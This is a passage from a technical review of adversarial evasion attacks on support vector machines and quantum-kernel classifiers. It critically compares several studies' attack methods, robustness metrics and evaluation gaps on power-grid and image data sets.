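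All the results the researchers measured come from gradient steps. They made 50 adversarial images for each classifier, stopping each search when the label flipped, so all 50 necessarily fool the classifier. They then added nine of the 50 to the test set, and accuracy fell to 0.91 for the larger circuit and 0.92 for the smaller.

These figures mostly reflect how many adversarial images were included in the test. With nine, the larger circuit's SVM classifies 99 of 109 images correctly. With all 50, it would have got 99 of 150 right, an accuracy of 0.66. The experiment shows that adversarial images exist for these classifiers, but Montalbano and Banchi don't report how often the search fails or how much the images have to change. They report that a person can still recognise most of the changed images, but in a few of their examples a hand turned smoothly into a breast, which is a large change.

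Experiments have shown much less about the combined objective. Montalbano and Banchi show only sample images for both circuits, all made with p = 3. They do not report a success rate, the lengths of the perturbations or the number of kernel values each image required. They also did not vary p and μ systematically or run the objective and the gradient steps on the same inputs. The images show that the objective can work, but not whether its perturbations are shorter or longer than those from gradient steps.

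Montalbano and Banchi expect concentration of kernel values to make attacks on complex circuits easier. Their experiments leave this open too, because with both circuits the kernel values of the training images were spread widely between 0 and 1.

### Retraining on adversarial images

Montalbano and Banchi added the other 41 adversarial images, correctly labeled, to the training set and retrained each SVM. Both SVMs then correctly classified all 109 images in the extended test set, including the nine adversarial ones. They conclude that this kind of training makes the classifier robust to evasion attacks.

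Nine images are too few for that conclusion. A classifier that failed on a quarter of such images would still get all nine right about 7.5% of the time. More seriously, the nine images were built to cross the old boundary, and retraining moved it. An attacker would search again for images that cross the new boundary, and Montalbano and Banchi describe no such attack. Their test on an IBM quantum processor, in which the retrained SVM correctly classified one adversarial image, has the same limits.

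In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) did attack their models again after retraining them on adversarial examples. The score under attack rose by only 0.012, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a quantum circuit trained much like a neural network, and fell by 0.253 for an ordinary neural network. Neither model was an SVM, so these results don't refute Montalbano and Banchi, but they show that a test on old adversarial examples may reveal little.

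### A high score under a weak attack

Islam and Shihavuddin's main data set contains measurements and logs from a laboratory model of a power grid. Each row records either a cyberattack or a natural event, and 71% are cyberattacks. They compressed 128 measurements into eight numbers and trained each model on 2,000 rows. The models included SVMs with two different kernels, a simulated eight-qubit fidelity kernel and an RBF kernel. An attacker could change each of the eight numbers by up to a fixed multiple of that number's standard deviation σ in the training data. The benchmark therefore limits distance instead of penalizing it, and has no weight μ to choose.

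The benchmark measures performance by macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 score combines precision, the share of rows labeled as that class that truly belong to it, and recall, the share of rows in the class that are labeled correctly. Some simple cases have the following scores on these data.

| Labels the classifier gives | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All correct | 1 |
| Random, in the right proportions | 0.50 |
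| "Cyberattack" for every row | 0.415 |
| All wrong | 0 |

Retention is the score under attack divided by the score without one. The table gives it for the two SVMs.

| | Quantum kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 without an attack | 0.563 | 0.587 |
| Retention, transferred attack, limit 0.5σ | 0.886 | 0.707 |
| Retention, white-box attack, most damaging limit | 0.023 (at 0.3σ) | 0.243 (at 0.1σ) |
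| Retention, white-box attack, limit 0.5σ | 0.064 | 0.685 |
| Labels flipped by random noise of 0.5σ | 45% | 24% |

In the transferred attack, Islam and Shihavuddin built the perturbations against a small neural network and then applied them to the SVMs. The quantum kernel kept 0.886 of its score, the most of any model in the benchmark, but that score fell from 0.563 to 0.499, which is no better than random labelling. A classifier that starts so close to chance can keep most of its score even after losing all its predictive ability.

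The white-box attack followed the gradient of the quantum kernel's own decision function, computed in the simulator. It left a macro-F1 of 0.013, so nearly every label was wrong. In the same run, the transferred attack had left the classifier with 0.917 of its score. (The 0.886 in the table is an average over ten trained copies of the neural network.)

Part of the difference came from using a poor substitute, a neural network that labelled 96.6% of rows as cyberattacks and scored below chance. The quantum SVM's retention fell to 0.74 when the substitute was a better-trained network and to 0.70 when it was the RBF SVM. Both values are still far above 0.023, so even the better substitutes were much less effective than access to the model.

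Access to the gradient mattered less. Square search, which tries random changes and uses only the classifier's scores, brought the quantum SVM down to 0.007 with about 600 queries per example. This is encouraging for Montalbano and Banchi's idea of attacking a quantum kernel through function values alone, although this classifier has eight inputs and theirs have 80 or 256. Their quantum processor would take about 80 hours to compute 600 values of f for each example.

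Attacks succeeded even when the classifier started with a high score. Islam and Shihavuddin also simulated two power grids on which the quantum SVM scored at least 0.988 without an attack. A white-box attack that respected the physics of the grid cut its score to 0.26 on one grid and 0.25 on the other, below the 0.333 that giving every example the same label would score on those data.

The gap between the two kernels is less general. It persisted when Islam and Shihavuddin retrained both SVMs on a split whose training set had far fewer near-copies of test rows. But on gas pipeline data, retention was 0.124 for the quantum kernel and 0.152 for the RBF kernel, and on the simulated grids the gap was under 0.1.

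### Crossing the boundary or leaving the data

With the same white-box access, an attack can cause two different failures, depending on what it optimises. The attack in the table raises the classification loss by lowering y f. Islam and Shihavuddin compared it with an attack that lowers the average kernel value between the input and the support vectors, which moves the input away from all of them in feature space.

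This second attack never lowered the quantum SVM's score below the score for constant labels, even with a limit of 2σ. The SVM's lowest score was 0.441, when it gave 96% of rows the same label. Within 0.5σ, the attack did hardly any damage, leaving the score between 0.49 and 0.57.

Far from all the support vectors, f is close to the constant b, so this attack pushes every input towards the same label, which is the correct one for many of them. The attack hinge avoids this because it contains y f and so rewards moving each input towards its own wrong side. Its gradient points the same way as the loss-raising attack's, at least while the hinge is positive. The experiment therefore supports basing the misclassification term on f rather than on distance from the training data, though it does not test the hinge itself.

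### A larger limit and a higher score

The RBF SVM's retention under the white-box attack was 0.243 with a perturbation limit of 0.1σ and 0.685 with a limit of 0.5σ. A perfect attack would do at least as well with the larger limit, which allows every perturbation the smaller one does. At 0.5σ, the classifier gave almost every row the same label, and its macro-F1 was within 0.013 of the score for constant labels. At 0.1σ, many of its labels were wrong, which gives a lower score than constant labels do.

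The width of the kernel makes this plausible. Islam and Shihavuddin's tuned RBF kernel has γ = 4.19. If an input starts on a support vector and all eight of its numbers change by 0.1σ, the kernel value between the two falls from 1 to 0.72. With a change of 0.5σ, it falls to 0.0002. The larger limit therefore lets the input move into a flat region.

The attack also took 20 steps, each a quarter of the limit in length, so its steps at 0.5σ were five times as long as at 0.1σ. Steps that long could jump over a narrow region where the label flips. Islam and Shihavuddin acknowledge that the attack had not converged at the larger limits, and they report the most damaging limit for each model. Testing only at 0.5σ would have greatly overstated this SVM's robustness.

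A distance penalty might help here, because it pulls an input back towards x whenever f goes flat, while a distance limit has no effect until the input reaches it. But the pull could also make the input settle on the original side, as in the earlier one-dimensional example.

### When noise beats a search for the shortest change

Islam and Shihavuddin also ran HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels and searches for the smallest input change that flips one. The quantum SVM appeared very robust to it. With about 600 queries per input, the median change needed averaged 3.41σ over ten restarts, compared with 0.88σ or less for every classical model. Individual restarts ranged from 0.57σ to 4.99σ.

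Tests with random noise showed that HopSkipJump overestimated the distance from some inputs to their nearest adversarial example. Noise of 0.5σ flipped 45% of the quantum SVM's labels, the most of any model. Of 100 test rows, the SVM labelled 67 as cyberattacks, and for 28 of those the noise flipped the label in at least two of three draws. For 22 to 27 of those 28, the closest adversarial example HopSkipJump found was more than 0.5σ away, although random noise found a closer one. With about 10,900 queries per input, HopSkipJump still overestimated the distance for 18 to 22 of them.

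The likely cause is a boundary that folds back on itself. HopSkipJump bisects the line between the original input and a point with the other label, and if that line crosses the boundary several times, bisection can settle on a distant crossing. Islam and Shihavuddin drew random lines within 0.5σ of the test rows and found that the quantum SVM's label changed more than once along 26% of them, compared with 17% for the RBF SVM. They did not count crossings along the lines HopSkipJump used. The same problem would affect an attacker who shortens a perturbation from the combined objective by bisecting back towards x. Testing a few evenly spaced points on the line first would find some of the nearer crossings.

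### SVMs against neural networks

Yadav and colleagues published the broader comparison in November 2026. They attacked SVMs, other kernel machines and neural networks on several image sets and measured robust accuracy. This is the share of test images a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a Euclidean change of up to 0.88 in a 784-pixel image.

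The table shows robust accuracy in per cent on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). The Gaussian kernel, also called the RBF kernel, uses the squared distance between two inputs. The Laplacian kernel uses the distance itself, so it falls more slowly far from a training point. LeNet is a small image network, and WideResNet is a much larger one.

| Model | Fashion, no attack | Fashion, 8/255 | Fashion, 20/255 | KMNIST, no attack | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
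|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |

On the clothing pictures, both SVMs did far better under attack than either network. Yadav and colleagues conclude more generally that kernel machines are more robust than networks trained in the standard way. The KMNIST results support this less well. At 8/255 both networks beat both SVMs, and at 20/255 only the Laplacian SVM was ahead of LeNet, by less than three points.

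The study's most striking results also come from a kernel machine that is not an SVM, a Gaussian kernel model trained with logistic loss. It kept an accuracy of 73.4% on KMNIST under attacks limited to 40/255. For the Gaussian SVM, Yadav and colleagues report 16.2% in their text and 3.9% in their table, both below the 28.0% of a LeNet trained to resist attacks. The two kernel models use the same type of kernel but differ in training loss and tuning, so a result for kernel machines in general may not hold for SVMs.

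Yadav and colleagues cite earlier, less favourable evidence from a 2021 master's thesis by Wang, which found that linear and Gaussian SVMs were not robust. They attribute robustness in the Gaussian case to proper tuning.

They also estimated the smallest successful change for individual images by bisecting on the pixel limit. For the median of 423 KMNIST test images, the kernel model with logistic loss needed a change nearly twice as large as networks trained to resist attacks did. None of the kernel models named in this comparison is an SVM. Each estimate is also only an upper bound, so if the attack works less well on kernel machines than on networks, the ratio overstates the kernel machines' advantage.

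### Kernel width

Han and Rubinstein found that gradient descent fails much more often against narrow RBF kernels. The 2026 studies add to this finding but measure different things.

Yadav and colleagues varied the kernel width in models trained with squared loss, which are not SVMs. With a Laplacian kernel, models with narrower kernels generally kept more accuracy under strong attacks but were sometimes less accurate without an attack. With a Gaussian kernel, the pattern was less regular and depended on the data set.

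Islam and Shihavuddin varied γ for an RBF SVM and counted how many labels random noise of 0.5σ flipped.

| γ | 0.042 | 0.42 | 4.2 | 42 | 419 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped by noise | 42% | 18% | 23% | 15% | 4% |
| Macro-F1 without an attack | 0.536 | 0.618 | 0.558 | 0.534 | 0.474 |

The narrowest kernel looks the most robust because it gives 96% of points the same label, so its answer is hard to change. Their white-box attack removed this advantage. At every width they tried, the most damaging limit brought the RBF SVM's score at least 0.27 below the score for constant labels. Narrow kernels therefore resisted noise but not an attacker who knew the model. Han and Rubinstein also succeeded in attacking narrow kernels, using the ratio of class scores.

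### Were the attacks strong enough?

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines because the attacks were developed for neural networks. They think this is unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces on which gradient attacks work well.

A smooth classifier can still send descent in the wrong direction, as the earlier one-dimensional RBF classifier does from x = 2. Islam and Shihavuddin's RBF SVM is also smooth, but a gradient attack did less damage to it when the limit was larger.

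Yadav and colleagues found some further support when they repeated the attacks with SPSA, a gradient-free method. At every limit, SPSA reduced the accuracy of both SVMs less than the gradient attack did. On KMNIST at a limit of 40/255, the Laplacian SVM had 69.2% accuracy under SPSA and 11.4% under the gradient attack.

SPSA can detect some failures of gradient attacks. On KMNIST at 8/255, an approximate Laplacian kernel machine built from random features kept 84.6% accuracy under the gradient attack but 30.1% under SPSA. Yadav and colleagues therefore warn against trusting the gradient results for that model.

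The check is less informative about local minima. Yadav and colleagues placed SPSA's test points at most 0.001 from the current image along each coordinate, so SPSA measured almost the same local slope as the gradient attack. Its measurements were also noisier because it used only 16 random directions for 784 pixels.

Better evidence comes from the largest limit they tested, 55/255. At that limit, the gradient attack left the Gaussian SVM with 0.00% accuracy on FashionMNIST and 0.13% on KMNIST, and the Laplacian SVM with 0.27% and 0.91%. The search reached a wrong label for nearly every image, so it was not generally stuck. It may still have missed closer adversarial examples at the smaller limits used for the comparison with neural networks.

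The doubt is greater for the Laplacian model with logistic loss. Its accuracy on FashionMNIST fell only from 33.8% at a limit of 32/255 to 26.0% at 55/255, and the attack may have stopped making progress on the remaining images. Starting the search from an image of another class, as Stefanopoulos and Voskou did for their neural network, would help show whether those images have any adversarial examples within the limit.
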